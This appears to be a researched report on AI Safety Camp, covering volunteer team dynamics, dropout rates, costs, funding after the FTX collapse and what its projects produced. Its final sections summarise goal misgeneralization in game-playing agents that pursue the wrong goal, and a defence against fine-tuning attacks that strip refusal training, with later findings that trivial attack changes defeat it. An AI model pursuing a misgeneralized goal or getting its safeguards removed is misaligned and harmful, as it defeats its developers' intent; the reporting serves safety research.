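Leads have other commitments too. AI Safety Camp (2023) reports in its summaries of the eighth edition that the lead of a project on "cyborgism", or using language models to extend human thinking, fell ill at the start and often had to put other things first. The team carried on, with eleven members and four outside collaborators spread over six smaller projects. According to the summary they "went above and beyond", but GPT-4 wrote most of it, so this may be weak evidence of how well they did. Having six projects probably helped, because no single absence could stop all of them, whereas three people trying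 to prove one theorem would have had a harder time without their lead.

Time zones are a problem even when everyone is motivated. In January, a meeting at 6 p.m. Berlin time starts at 9 a.m. in San Francisco and 10:30 p.m. in Bangalore. A team can put up with that once a week, but its members can't easily work together on ordinary evenings, because no hour is evening in all three cities.

Tutke's *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a programme whose participants worked together less than the organisers had hoped. The Finnish Center for Safe AI (Tutke) and Effective Altruism Finland ran the bootcamp in the summer of 2025 for 12 people, with five weeks of remote study and then a week together in Finland. Participants lived as far apart as East Asia and the American west coast. The organisers set up an online workspace and offered to match people to write code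 in pairs, but this happened only a few times. They blamed the time differences, the different speeds at which people moved through the material, and their own failure to arrange social activities at the start. Only three pairs formed for the project week, and several people said afterwards that they would probably have preferred to work with someone.

The participants could manage without each other because they followed a set curriculum. Members of a research team usually need each other's results, so the same obstacles should hurt an AISC team more. But an AISC team is small enough to choose its own meeting time, and its lead can turn down an applicant whose evenings never overlap with anyone else's.

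Uneven skills cause trouble even when people meet in person. In the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course that met on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne, the organisers gave everyone a new programming partner each week, expecting a mix of experience to help people learn. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, participants sometimes felt that the mismatch held them back, and they weren't always fully engaged in their pairs. Weekly rotation limits a bad match to one week. A project team keeps the same members throughout, so its most skilled programmer may do most of the work or spend most of the time explaining it.

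Unclear tasks are harder to spot from outside, because a team that is talking looks busy. Jeremy Gillen's AISC8 team set out to study variations on the quantilizer, a proposed algorithm that picks at random from an AI's better options instead of always taking the one that scores highest, since the top option may score well only because of a mistake in the scoring. The team spent most of its time discussing the foundations and philosophy of agents. It reached the useful conclusion that an AI with well-calibrated beliefs about what people want should maximise the expected result, so the case for not maximising depends on its beliefs being wrong in some way. This work wasn't in the plan, but it arguably addressed a question to settle before designing more variations. A lead can't always tell in week 3 whether such a discussion is a distraction or part of the research.

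### A project that started its experiment too late

The most candid account of a project going wrong comes from an AISC5 team. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether a reputation system could stop selfish AI agents from using up a shared resource. In their simulation, ten agents gather apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so an agent that strips an area harms everyone. Agents can "tag" a competitor with a beam that disables it for 25 time steps. The team gave each agent a visible score that fell when the agent tagged another or took an apple the area could not spare. They hoped agents would learn to cooperate with high scorers and tag low scorers.

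The researchers compared three cases: neither tagging nor scores, tagging alone, and tagging with scores. The agents had not learned to care about reputation. The scores slightly reduced tagging but had almost no effect on how much the agents gathered, how long the apples lasted or how equally the agents shared them.

Negative results are normal in research, but this one came close to the final presentations. The three team members had spent several months, most of the program, writing their own version of a simulation that DeepMind had already built. In their retrospective, they say they could have modified DeepMind's version instead. They also say that if they had recognised earlier that everything depended on the agents learning to use the scores, they could have changed their approach when this failed. They came away with a flexible simulation and a lot of debugging practice.

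The same team also wrote a summary for the end of the edition, which AI Safety Camp published in 2021. The summary explains the problem and the aim but, unlike the retrospective, leaves out the result. Anyone who relied on such summaries would miss many disappointments of this kind.

Another AISC5 team divided its work sensibly but "ran out of time before fitting all the pieces together". Its five members wanted to sort the neurons of a neural network into groups with different functions, hoping that each group would be easier to understand than the whole. They tried several measures of which neurons belong together, and methods to check whether the resulting groups were really separate and easier to interpret. They planned to continue over the summer. Splitting the work lets people keep their own hours, but at the end everyone has to understand everyone else's part.

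Even leads who know the program well can run out of time. Linda Linsefors, who helped run AISC8, also led a team in that edition, which studied how human values arise in the brain. At the end, the members were still writing their report, with more literature to read and results to combine, and expected to need a few more months. One member's side project did produce a post on the difference between wanting something and liking it.

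Paul Bricman's AISC8 project had a better reason to change, because the team found fundamental problems with the original proposal. Just before the camp, Bricman had tried to train a language model to reason better by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. The team found the problems by examining whether winning a debate is a good stand-in for seeking the truth. Three months of part-time work is fairly little work for learning that an idea needs rethinking. A completion rate would not distinguish this project from one that went to plan, and a list of trained models would make it look like a failure.

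### Ways to hold a team together

Volunteers have no pay to lose, and one who stops replying to messages loses little except the goodwill of teammates who may live on other continents. Programs therefore try to select people who will stay. AI Safety Camp judges leads partly on their commitment and available time, and leads can judge their own applicants the same way. The Finnish organisers asked interviewees about their other commitments and whether they would pay for their own flights to Finland, which is a more informative question than whether they feel motivated.

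Keen applicants overcommit often enough that SPAR had a rule for it. Mentees could join several projects, but SPAR would contact anyone whose total came to more than 30 hours a week to check that they could keep it up. This threshold would miss someone with a full-time job who took on 25 hours of research, even though that person is likely to struggle.

Deposits and stipends can both help keep participants committed. TARA took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each participant and paid back 165 to those who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. AI Safety Camp's organisers describe stipends as a commitment device in their *Funding case* for the eleventh edition, though most recent participants have not received one.

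Once the work begins, it is mainly the weekly meeting that keeps people accountable. Each person has a reason to get something done before it, and the lead can see who hasn't. SPAR also expected every team to keep some kind of task list. The two organisers of the Finnish bootcamp went without one because they assumed their jobs were straightforward, and they lost a lot of time to improvised meetings about who was doing what, even though they had only each other to coordinate with.

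Several AISC11 leads divided the work into roles before they recruited. One project on AI Safety Camp's list, which aimed to help social scientists test AI models without becoming engineers, asked for eight people: a research manager, three researchers, three people to build software and one to find users for it. The software was meant to put the researchers' framework into practice, so if the framework were late, the builders would have to wait or guess, though they could improve an existing prototype in the meantime. The work in the YouTube project on the same list is easier to divide because each member writes at least one script of their own, so if one person leaves, the channel has one video fewer.

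A third AISC11 team, which planned to model the routes to an international treaty pausing AI, wanted a modeller, a researcher and a writer, but asked the writer to be willing to learn the basics of the other two jobs. This takes some time at the start, but is probably worthwhile in a team this small, because otherwise the modelling would end if the modeller left.

Two leads are safer than one because one can keep the project going if the other leaves. In AI Safety Camp's template, the lead covers for anyone who drops an essential task, but nobody covers for a lead who disappears. The AISC9 organisers wrote that they were "just there at the start", so teams could expect little help from them after the launch. SPAR lets mentors run a project together, as Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri have done.

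In the example of the two people who leave after week 4, a SPAR midterm report in week 7 would reach the organisers three weeks after the departures, with half the project still to go. The organisers could then help the mentor reduce the plan. Reducing it early is often the best available remedy. The Finnish organisers found several participants very stressed, and sometimes dropped part of the agreed workload because people would otherwise have quit. Karl von Wendt's AISC8 team, which mapped the ways AI could become uncontrollable, similarly narrowed its subject by choosing two of the many possibilities and writing a detailed story about each.

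The last remedy is a final presentation on a fixed date. It forces a team to have something to show, gives tired volunteers an end to look forward to, and protects them from open-ended obligations. AI Safety Camp advises people not to commit to anything beyond the official end until they know they work well together. But a team can present before finishing its project. All 14 AISC8 teams presented at the closing weekend, and most were still working on their projects.

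### How many people finish

Neither AISC nor SPAR appears to publish dropout figures regularly. The closest figures are in AISC's statistics for its ninth edition, which include 122 team members "joining camp" and 108 "leaving camp". "Leaving camp" almost certainly means finishing it, since the organisers also use the phrase for the roughly 402 people who have been through the program as a whole. If so, 14 people, or 11 percent, dropped out.

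This dropout is lower than one might expect for unpaid work, but the figure needs caution. The organisers don't say how much a person had to do to count as still there in April. AI Safety Camp's other totals for the same edition rise from 130 participants in January to 159 at the end, but the later figure presumably includes leads, so the two aren't comparable. The entry for AISC10 also gives 108, but that is another number left over from the year before, so it can't be counted as a second observation.

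More people dropped out of AISC9 before it began than during it. Leads accepted 156 applicants, and 34 of them (22 percent) never joined. For AISC10, 17 of 173 (10 percent) never joined. The first three camps, which required travel, lost a larger share. Of the 104 people accepted, 29 (28 percent) did not take part, and some of them may have had better offers. These losses do less harm than a departure in March, because a lead who learns in January that someone isn't coming can still rearrange the work, and AISC9 took on four late applicants.

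According to AISC's statistics, five entire AISC9 projects were cancelled and two split. If each split turned one project into two, the 29 listed projects would have become 26, which is the number AI Safety Camp counted in January. The cancellations therefore probably came before the work started or very soon afterwards, and few teams, if any, collapsed completely halfway through. The organisers give no reasons for the cancellations.

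The only SPAR figures that resemble a completion rate are misleading. SPAR offered 46 projects for Spring 2025 and advertised more than 45 for that round's Demo Day, which would mean that almost every project finished. But the two lists evidently don't match, since the autumn Demo Day that Topaz and colleagues announced had more projects than the autumn round. Mentors may also cancel a project without penalty until they have accepted mentees, and Demo Day posters may present unfinished work.

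Other programs have published better figures, although none of them runs quite the same kind of team.

| Program | Format | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC9 (2024) | Online project teams, at least 5 hours a week | 122 | 108 (89%), if "leaving" means finishing |
| TARA (2025) | Saturdays in person, 14 weeks | 21 | 19 (90%) |
| AI Safety Collab (winter 2023) | Online discussion course | 63 | 30 (48%) |

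AI Safety Collab had 118 applicants for its winter 2023 course. Nearly all confirmed their place, but 55 never came to a session. Among the 63 who did, weekly attendance fell from about 90 percent to about 40 percent by week 8, and fewer than five people or groups submitted a project. An AISC team has good reason to expect better, because a lead selected its members and four or five colleagues will notice when one is missing, whereas a discussion group can go ahead without any particular person. The steady decline is still a warning about unpaid evening commitments, especially for a plan that leaves the hardest work until April.

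TARA's time commitment is closer to AISC's. Saturday sessions lasted seven and a half hours, and outside the project phase participants studied for almost three and a half more during the week, so they spent about eleven hours a week for 14 weeks. Nineteen of 21 (90 percent) stayed to the end. But they met in person, had put down a deposit and followed a curriculum for most of the course, and with only one group there is no way to tell which of these mattered. Those who finished guessed, on average, that they would have had a 41.8 percent chance of completing the curriculum alone. TARA can't be credited with the whole difference, because the question was about the full curriculum, which TARA had shortened considerably, and people who have just finished a course they enjoyed are likely to overstate how much it helped.

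The Finnish bootcamp's organisers aimed to lose no more than a third of their participants, a rate that people who had run similar programs called respectable. MATS reports that nobody left its Spring 2024 extension early, but everyone there took part full-time and had already completed the main program, so this result is little help in predicting dropout among volunteers with jobs.

Staying to the end also doesn't show that a participant got much done. On AISC's feedback forms, participants in five online editions rated their satisfaction with their own productivity between 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5, always lower than their satisfaction with the camp. The score hardly changed as the program went from ten days to several months, and as the choice of topics moved from participants to mentors and then to leads. Conscientious people may simply rate themselves this way, or spare time may be the main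 limit on these teams, and changing who picks the topic may not affect that limit much. Only 44 people filled in the form for AISC9, and those who had quit are unlikely to be among them.

### What AI tools change

Neither program seems to have measured how AI coding and research tools affect its teams, so the evidence is anecdotal. The teacher at the Finnish bootcamp was available for three or four hours a day, which could not suit every time zone. He or she reports that language models were by then good enough to give participants significant help. This helps remote teams because a member who gets stuck late in the evening no longer has to wait for someone in another country to wake up. In AISC11, Martin Leitgab encouraged team members to use AI coding tools on a project about models' preferences, as long as they were open about it and delivered robust, tested code.

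The AISC5 apple simulation was a well-defined program with a published model to copy, the sort of task that coding agents now handle well. With their help, three volunteers could probably have run the first experiment within a couple of weeks and spent the remaining months finding out why the simulated agents ignored reputation. Coding agents also make departures less disruptive, since they can explain a former member's code to the rest of the team.

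Gillen's team would have gained much less from coding agents, because its members were trying to decide which question to ask and would still have had to agree on one. Agents may even add coordination work, because five people who each have one can produce five incompatible sets of results between weekly calls, and someone must check them all.

AI agents also change what a lead gains from having a team. A SPAR mentor who used to need three mentees to run a set of experiments may now find it quicker to run them alone with an agent than to spend several hours a week in meetings. This matters less for AISC if Linsefors is right that the program exists mainly for people to learn by doing. But its leads would then have to leave worthwhile work for their team members, even when an agent could finish it before the next call.

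## What the camp costs and who has paid for it

Volunteers do nearly all the research at AI Safety Camp (AISC), so most of the effort behind an edition never appears in its accounts. The organisers have also paid for different things in different years, which makes their published costs per person hard to compare.

The first camp, in Las Palmas in 2018, cost €11,572, or €579 for each of its 20 participants. That is about €58 a day for ten days, which can't have covered much more than rooms and meals. In the table below, the figures for AISC10 come from the final report Ellen gave to donors, and the others come from AI Safety Camp's statistics.

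| Edition | Recorded cost | Per person | What the money covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 (2018) | €11,572 | €579 | Ten-day camp |
| AISC2 (2018) | €14,762 | €547 | Ten-day camp |
| AISC3 (2019) | About €20,986 | €750 | Ten-day camp |
| AISC4 (2020) | $11,162 | $465 | Ten-day online camp |
| AISC5 (2021) | $10,191 | $463 | Online program |
| AISC6 (2022) | $3,013 | $67 | Running expenses only |
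| AISC7 (2022) | About $24,000 | About $2,000 | Ten-day retreat, without the promised stipends |
| AISC8 (2023) | $31,433 | $383 | Almost entirely stipends |
| AISC9 (2024) | $93,760 | $770 | Almost entirely stipends |
| AISC10 (2025) | $189,000 | About $1,010 | Salaries, stipends and expenses |

The organisers calculated that AISC9 cost $770 for each of its 122 team members. Divided among all 159 participants, the cost was $590 each. Apart from stipends, the only recorded expense was $160, mainly for an online meeting tool. These figures exclude back pay that the two organisers, who worked as volunteers, arranged later.

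The AISC10 accounts are more complete. Three organisers shared $110,000, participants received $76,000 in stipends, and the other $3,000 went to reimbursements and software. The total is about $6,100 for each of the 31 teams.

### The price of one project

AI Safety Camp asked for $40,000 to fund AISC11, on top of about $21,000 left over from earlier editions. The $61,000 would pay Robert Kralisch and Ellen $30,500 each to run 25 projects. That is $2,440 per project, or about $490 per person for a team of five including the lead.

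With another $30,000, the organisers would have hired a third person and taken 10 more projects, at $3,000 each. A bigger edition would not have been cheaper per project, because the organisers give feedback on every proposal.

Stipends change the budget completely. The organisers' rates were $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member, plus a 9 percent administration fee, so a team of five would cost

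($1,500 + 4 × $1,000) × 1.09 = $5,995.

The project would then cost $8,435, or about $1,690 per person, with stipends making up 71 percent of that. Across 25 projects, stipends would come to about $150,000, compared with $61,000 for the organisers.

The organisers pay stipends only to people who indicate that the money would help their work. They pay leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. In AISC10 only the first two groups received stipends, which made up 40 percent of spending. A team member who works 140 hours for $1,000 earns about $7 an hour, which is not much in London but could replace the income from a part-time job in some of the countries where participants live.

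In the comments on Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (2025), John Salter suggested that stipends might account for over 80 percent of the camp's cost and under 20 percent of its benefit. Linsefors put their share of the cost at 76 percent in the fully funded version (she seems to have left out the $21,000 in hand) and agreed that they provided not much more than 20 percent of the value. She called stipends the least cost-effective part of the camp, but thought the ones for low-income countries were probably worth paying.

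If both of her figures are right, a dollar spent on the rest of the program achieves, on average, about 13 times as much as a dollar of stipends. But once the organisers have a salary, doubling it would not double the value of the camp, so the next dollar might do more good as a stipend.

Chris Leong said his stipend as a lead had reduced his money worries and let him concentrate on the work. Tristan Williams, another lead, thought there were reasonable doubts about stipends, but not about paying organisers. AISC11 offered stipends only to participants in low-income countries and still listed 27 projects. Many leads are evidently willing to work without a stipend, though the count leaves out people who couldn't afford to.

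### What $490 leaves out

Twenty-five teams of five, at 140 hours a person, put in 17,500 hours. At $20 an hour, that labour would cost $350,000, nearly six times the organisers' salaries. Including it would raise the cost per person from $490 to about $3,290. Participants gain some practice from the work, so not every hour is a loss, but they could have practised on something else. A donor who sees only the $490 will underestimate what a poor project wastes.

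Low pay for the organisers hides another part of the cost. In its appeal for AISC10, AI Safety Camp calculated salaries at $7,000 per person per month. At that rate, $30,500 covers a little over four months of one organiser's salary, but preparation starts in August and teams finish in April. The organisers don't work full-time throughout, but according to the same appeal, four paid months each would cover only the minimum needed to get the program started, with no continuing support for teams and no time to evaluate or improve it.

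The budget for AISC12 is less tight: on its page for that edition, AI Safety Camp put basic costs at $126,000. With 27 projects, as in AISC11, that would be about $4,670 each, or $930 per person in teams of five. If every team used its full $1,000 for tools and computing, $99,000 would remain, mostly for salaries. Much of the apparent rise since AISC11 therefore comes from paying the organisers closer to a normal wage.

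Full-time programs are still far more expensive. MATS pays a stipend of $1,250 a week, or $12,500 over its ten-week Autumn 2026 program, before any spending on offices or staff. That is about 26 times AISC11's minimum cost per person and more than seven times its cost per person with full stipends.

The gap is smaller when costs are calculated per hour. MATS costs at least $31 an hour over ten 40-hour weeks, compared with $3.50 for AISC11's basic version and $12 for the version with stipends. Jay Bailey, who supported the AISC11 appeal, considered the camp the most effective way he knew to turn money into AI safety talent, but said this was "largely based on vibes". Judging which program is better value also requires some idea of what participants go on to do.

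### From small grants to the FTX collapse

The three residential camps of 2018 and 2019 received about €49,500 in total. For Toronto in 2020, the organisers raised $40,014, most of which they carried over to AISC5. By July 2022, according to a summary of AI Safety Camp's funding, the program had received $180,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and $290,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of FTX.

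Nearly half of that $600,000 had come from FTX. After FTX collapsed, the organisers froze $255,000. They then didn't pay the stipends they had promised for AISC7, restricted stipends for AISC8, and froze salaries in June 2023.

By the end of 2023 the camp had $99,000 left from SFF, which it could only spend on stipends. AISC9 therefore paid its participants $93,600, while the two people running it worked unpaid. The organisers could hardly repeat this arrangement, because they could not use the grant to pay anyone to organise the next edition.

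### Three campaigns

In January 2024 the organisers warned that AISC9 might be the last edition. They had no savings left to live on while they volunteered again. A former participant had donated €5,000, and five people had pledged a total of $7,000 on Manifund, but those pledges would lapse unless the total reached $28,000. Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks at the organisers' request, and the first batch of donations came to $48,257.

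This saved the camp, though it was less than the $58,000 the organisers had budgeted for their cheapest version. Later gifts brought the total to $68,463. The table adds up the donations in the Manifund ledger and leaves out money given by other routes, such as $7,500 from private donors for AISC10.

| Campaign | Minimum | Hoped for | Donations | Raised | Share from the two largest gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
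| AISC10, from late 2023 | $28,000 | $58,000 to $313,000 | 35 | $68,463 | 44% |
| AISC11, from late 2024 | $15,000 | $40,000 to $300,000 | 25 | $45,185 | 71% |
| AISC12, early 2026 | $20,000 | $90,000 | 5 | $40,290 | Over 99% |

AISC10 cost $189,000. The organisers listed $103,000 of income for it, from Manifund, other private donors and a $30,000 preliminary grant from SFF, which leaves $86,000 unexplained. In mid-2024 Ellen announced that they had found money for back pay and the next edition's salaries, but didn't name the source. It may have been some of the frozen FTX money.

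The AISC11 campaign also nearly failed, with only about $6,000 in pledges shortly before its February 1, 2025 deadline. It then reached exactly $40,000, the sum needed for 25 projects. One gift was for $12,020, so the donor probably chose the amount to close the gap.

For AISC12, SFF had promised to match outside donations one for one until March 31, 2026, with up to $90,000 of matching money still available. The campaign's goal on Ellen's Manifund page was also $90,000, so meeting it would have produced $180,000, enough for basic costs and some reserves. With six weeks to go, the page showed nothing raised. A single gift of $40,000 then took the campaign past its minimum, and the organisers later reported that $50,000 of matching money remained. Only $290 more came in through Manifund, so unless people gave elsewhere, the camp left most of that $50,000 unclaimed.

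Crowdfunding has kept the camp running but has not given it a broad base of donors. In each campaign, one or two people have given a larger share of the money.

Institutional funding has returned, however. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $200,000 for the camp, of which $110,000 depended on matching donations. In 2026 the fund recommended $90,000 plus $28,000 in matching money from Jaan Tallinn, and $137,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. The unconditional part of the 2026 recommendation, $227,000, is more than the full $180,000 the organisers had wanted for AISC12.

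### Why the money ran short

While AISC11 was raising money, Austin Chen of Manifund was puzzled that other donors weren't more enthusiastic. He wondered whether the camp had become worse, as Oliver Habryka maintained, or was just bad at fundraising. Linsefors replied that money had been scarcer for everyone in AI safety since FTX collapsed. SFF had given the organisers a similar reason for not awarding AISC10 a main grant, saying it had been overwhelmed by about 100 projects.

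A shortage of funding explains the camp's 2023 crisis fairly well, because the camp lost access to $255,000 within months, but it doesn't explain why other programs did better. In its 2024 round, SFF recommended $639,000 for MATS and $294,000 for Apart Research. It also recommended $135,000 for the effort to formalise AI's uncontrollability, which had begun at AISC7, but it lists no grant to the camp itself.

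Some funders had doubts about the camp. The organisers reported that one person had evaluated it for both SFF and LTFF in the previous round. He was too busy to look closely again, but guessed that he wouldn't be very interested in most of the projects or in the work on stopping AI. Two refusals based on the same person's judgment are much weaker evidence against a program than two independent ones.

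The 2025 grant round suggests that evaluators still disagree about the camp. SFF divided them into tracks, and all $200,000 for the camp came from the three people on the Freedom Track. They included Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer whose praise the camp quotes in its appeals, and Nell Watson, who had said that AISC supported her projects over several editions. The six evaluators on the Main Track recommended nothing. They may still have seen value in the camp, since SFF asks evaluators how useful each additional dollar would be, and additional dollars are less useful once others have given. A general lack of money can't be the reason, because the whole round came to $34.9 million, well above the $10–20 million SFF had expected.

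The organisers accept part of the blame. They wrote in the AISC10 appeal that their situation resulted from spending little time on networking and explaining their views to funders. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, Ellen acknowledged that publicly criticising Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped. He also said that he and Linsefors weren't prepared to change their research focus to suit that funder, as he had heard another organisation had done. Linsefors doesn't write grant applications, so Ellen wrote them, and his views put off some of the people who read them.

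Lucius Bushnaq, who donated to AISC11, thought funders had been wrong about the camp from the start. He said that before the first edition, most people told the founders that AI safety didn't need training programs. The number of such programs today suggests those people were wrong about the general idea, but it can't show whether later evaluators were wrong about AISC's projects.

Chen also suspected a vicious circle in which organisers leave for lack of funding and donors then hold back because they left. The operations coordinator did have to leave after the 2023 salary freeze. But Linsefors said she left because she was tired of organising and tends to lose interest after running the same event a few times. The funding shortage began well before she left, so turnover can't have caused it, although turnover did give donors such as Chen another reason to hesitate.

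Losing the FTX money probably caused the emergency, and funders' doubts prolonged it. Better fundraising might have reached more private donors, but it would have been less likely to persuade an evaluator who had read the project list and disliked it.

### Whether it is cheaper to keep the camp alive

In the AISC11 appeal, the organisers conceded that many other programs now train newcomers and that the field was shorter of salary funding and management than of new talent. They argued that the camp was still worth sustaining because institutions might soon spend far more on AI safety and need people. If the organisers had taken other jobs by then, they said, someone would have to rebuild the program from scratch, which would cost more than keeping it running.

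The cheapest way to do that was the $15,000 option. With the $21,000 in hand, it would have paid Ellen and Kralisch $18,000 each to support about 10 projects and remain available. Suppose that this costs k a year, that n years pass before funding recovers, that a restart costs R, and that the chance of anyone wanting one is q. Leaving aside the value of the 10 projects, it is cheaper to keep the organisers than to restart if

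n × k < q × R.

If k is $36,000 a year, the wait is two years, and there is a 75 percent chance that somebody will want the camp back, R must be more than $96,000.

The appeal gives no estimate of R. Two new organisers, each paid $7,000 a month, could spend six months rebuilding the program for $84,000, which is slightly too little for the argument to work. They would inherit a proposal template, a calendar and the published experience of ten editions. The founders, who were volunteers, had none of these and went from a vague plan to a finished camp in about five months. But a restart would lose the previous organisers' contacts, and prospective leads would be out of the habit of looking for the camp each September. The numbers are too uncertain for the money alone to favour either side.

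The organisers' stronger argument is that it is hard to find people to run the camp. Linsefors estimated that without one person committed for the long term, the camp would have about a 50 percent chance of ending each year, which implies a one in eight chance of lasting three years. Ellen has been that person, helping with every edition, though only as an adviser for the second, while other organisers came and went. A donor who pays to keep the camp running is therefore mostly paying to keep Ellen, so the case for giving depends partly on how much the donor values his persistence and trusts his judgment.

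New organisers can also take over a program. Participants took over AISC after the first camp exhausted most of its founders, and SPAR grew much larger after Kairos took it on. Both programs were still running when new organisers took over, which supports keeping a program going until a successor appears. But these cases also suggest that paying the same organisers indefinitely isn't the only way to preserve a program.

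The organisers' forecast about funding proved correct. SFF's main round grew to $63.6 million in 2026, and the camp was still running and able to apply. Donors who gave about $88,000 in the first batches of the AISC10 and AISC11 campaigns helped it survive to receive recommendations of up to $455,000 over the next two years. SFF could have given that money to other programs if the camp had closed, so the larger sum doesn't measure what the rescue achieved. The camp no longer needs saving, so in their next appeal the organisers will have to show that another edition is worth $126,000 or more.

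## What the projects produced

On September 5, 2025, more than four months after AISC10 ended, AI Safety Camp published a list of what that edition's teams had produced. AISC11's teams were due to give short online talks in late April 2026, according to *MAISU 2026* (2026), and the edition's known results include the map of the doom debate by Sean Herrington's team. The organisers don't appear to have published a similar list for AISC11, so AISC10 is the latest edition whose results can be fully counted.

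### A count of AISC10

The table counts each of the 27 listed projects once, under the most substantial output the list gives for it. Some entries are little more than a title, so a few projects might belong a row higher or lower.

| Most substantial output listed | Projects |
|---|---|
| Paper confirmed as peer-reviewed | 0 |
| Other paper or preprint | 4 |
| Post, report or other document | 9 |
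| Software or tool | 4 |
| Web page, poster, sign-up form or list of links | 5 |
| Talk or slides only | 4 |
| New organisation | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 |

AI Safety Camp introduces the list by saying that a number of projects were published as papers. That may be true, but the entries don't show that reviewers had accepted any of the four papers. One team had submitted its paper to AAAI, a large AI conference, and was presumably waiting for a decision.

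*AI Safety Camp 10* announced 32 projects. Six of them do not appear in the later list of outputs, which includes one project that was not announced, for a total of 27. The program counted 31 teams, so about four probably started work but have no entry. Another project has an entry but no outputs, so about five of the 31 teams (16 percent) have nothing to show in the list. About 13 percent have a paper.

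The four papers came about in quite different ways. Sonakshi Chauhan's team altered language models' internal activity at punctuation marks to see how much the models depended on that activity. GPT-2 relied on punctuation in several layers, a DeepSeek model in only one, and Google's Gemma in none. Abram Demski, an established researcher, lectured to his team every week, met each member individually and had them help revise a paper on when an AI can trust a modified version of itself. Two members became co-authors. His project was closer to SPAR's model than to a team of near-equals.

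The other two teams answered different questions from the ones they had proposed. Łukasz Bartoszcze had planned to study how a model's safety varies between languages. His team instead wrote a survey of representation engineering, which means finding and editing the internal pattern a model uses for a concept such as honesty. Sohaib Imran had planned to test whether models learn to exploit flaws in their training after reading descriptions of them, but his team wrote about probability. Half of AISC10's papers would count as failures if the program were judged by whether teams delivered what they had promised.

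### What the count misses

The project with no listed output was a campaign for Stop AI. Its two members made videos, handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and, by their own account, talked to thousands of people. It is hard to say whether this did any good.

Two of the projects that produced only a talk or slides reported findings that would normally go into a paper. Benjamin Kolb's team compared quantilizers with a standard method that penalises an AI for straying too far from a reference behaviour. Jeremy Gillen's AISC8 team had also set out to study quantilizers. They did better than the standard method in both of the Kolb team's test settings, but the team had trouble finding suitable settings, so the result is modest evidence. Another team invented small worlds with random scientific laws and asked language models to discover the laws by experiment.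 The leading models of early 2025 could do it, but not reliably.

Some of the written outputs contain few results. Alice Rigg's team studied what is left out by sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. One set of experiments was inconclusive, and another stopped when the team got stuck training an additional tool. The team described this work in a long post, which is more useful to other researchers than publishing nothing, but it is in the same row of the table as finished work.

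A count of projects also ignores their size. The 23-member team that studied how models handle differential equations produced an intermediate report with two interactive tools, but its work counts as one project, like the two-person campaign. A count doesn't show whether anybody used the results either. Lovkush Agarwal's team made a small contribution that an outside group adopted. The team's template for steering a model's behaviour became part of the official code of Sakana's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research.

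### The agents that ran past the coin

The camp's best-known result comes from AISC5, in 2021. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau and James Le, working with Lee Sharkey, trained AI agents to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents still jumped over gaps and dodged enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

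The reward was correct. In every training level, "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same behaviour and earned the same reward, so training did not favour the first goal over the second. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This is potentially worse than an ordinary failure, because an agent that merely becomes confused can't do much. In a second experiment, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

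The team also found that moving the coin in as few as 2 percent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. This fix requires a developer to have already noticed the two goals that the agent might confuse, because otherwise they won't know what to vary.

Researchers had described this kind of failure in theory by 2019 but lacked a clear demonstration. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, covered the result in "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment". In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind collected more examples, including one with a language model. A year later, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined the inner workings of a maze agent from the original study. They found that it tracked the cheese as well as the corner, and that they could redirect it by changing a few internal signals. At least in the maze, then, the agent had learned several goals rather than a single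 wrong one, and which one prevailed depended on the situation.

The team formed at the camp and chose its own topic. AI Safety Camp's index of related posts shows that the members published two write-ups on June 23, 2021, about three weeks after the edition ended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022, and David Krueger, a professor at Cambridge, had joined as an author by then. The camp deserves credit for bringing the team together and for the first experiments, though the paper took another year. One success doesn't justify bringing back the old format, but it shows that a team could produce a strong result without a lead who had a finished plan.

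### Making a model hard to retrain for harm

A company can train a language model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the model can undo this training by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, often quickly and cheaply. Domenic Rosati's AISC9 team looked for a way to change a model beforehand so that such an attack would fail.

The team's method, representation noising, trains the model to minimise

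L = L(harmless) + α × L(noise) − β × L(harmful).

The first term is the model's error on harmless text, which should stay low. The last is its error on harmful text, which training raises because of the minus sign. The middle term measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful text is from random noise. It is meant to remove useful information about harmful subjects from all the model's layers, because raising the error alone would leave that information inside the model, where an attacker could quickly recover it. The numbers α and β set how much weight each aim gets.

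In tests, a small Llama 2 model treated this way resisted fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples and could still learn harmless tasks. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker could overcome the defence with more data or more aggressive training. It also worked only against the kinds of harm it had covered.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later showed, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that representation noising could fail after trivial changes to the attack, such as shuffling the order of the training examples. They found similar weaknesses in another defence and concluded that researchers could easily overestimate such methods. Representation noising is now known more as an early attempt at a hard problem than as a working safeguard.

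Most of the work probably happened at the camp. Rosati, the team's lead, posted the idea in November 2023, the edition ran from January to April 2024, and the paper came out in May. But its ten authors include senior academics from Rosati's university. The team had the expert supervision that many AISC teams lack, but it came from that university rather than the program.

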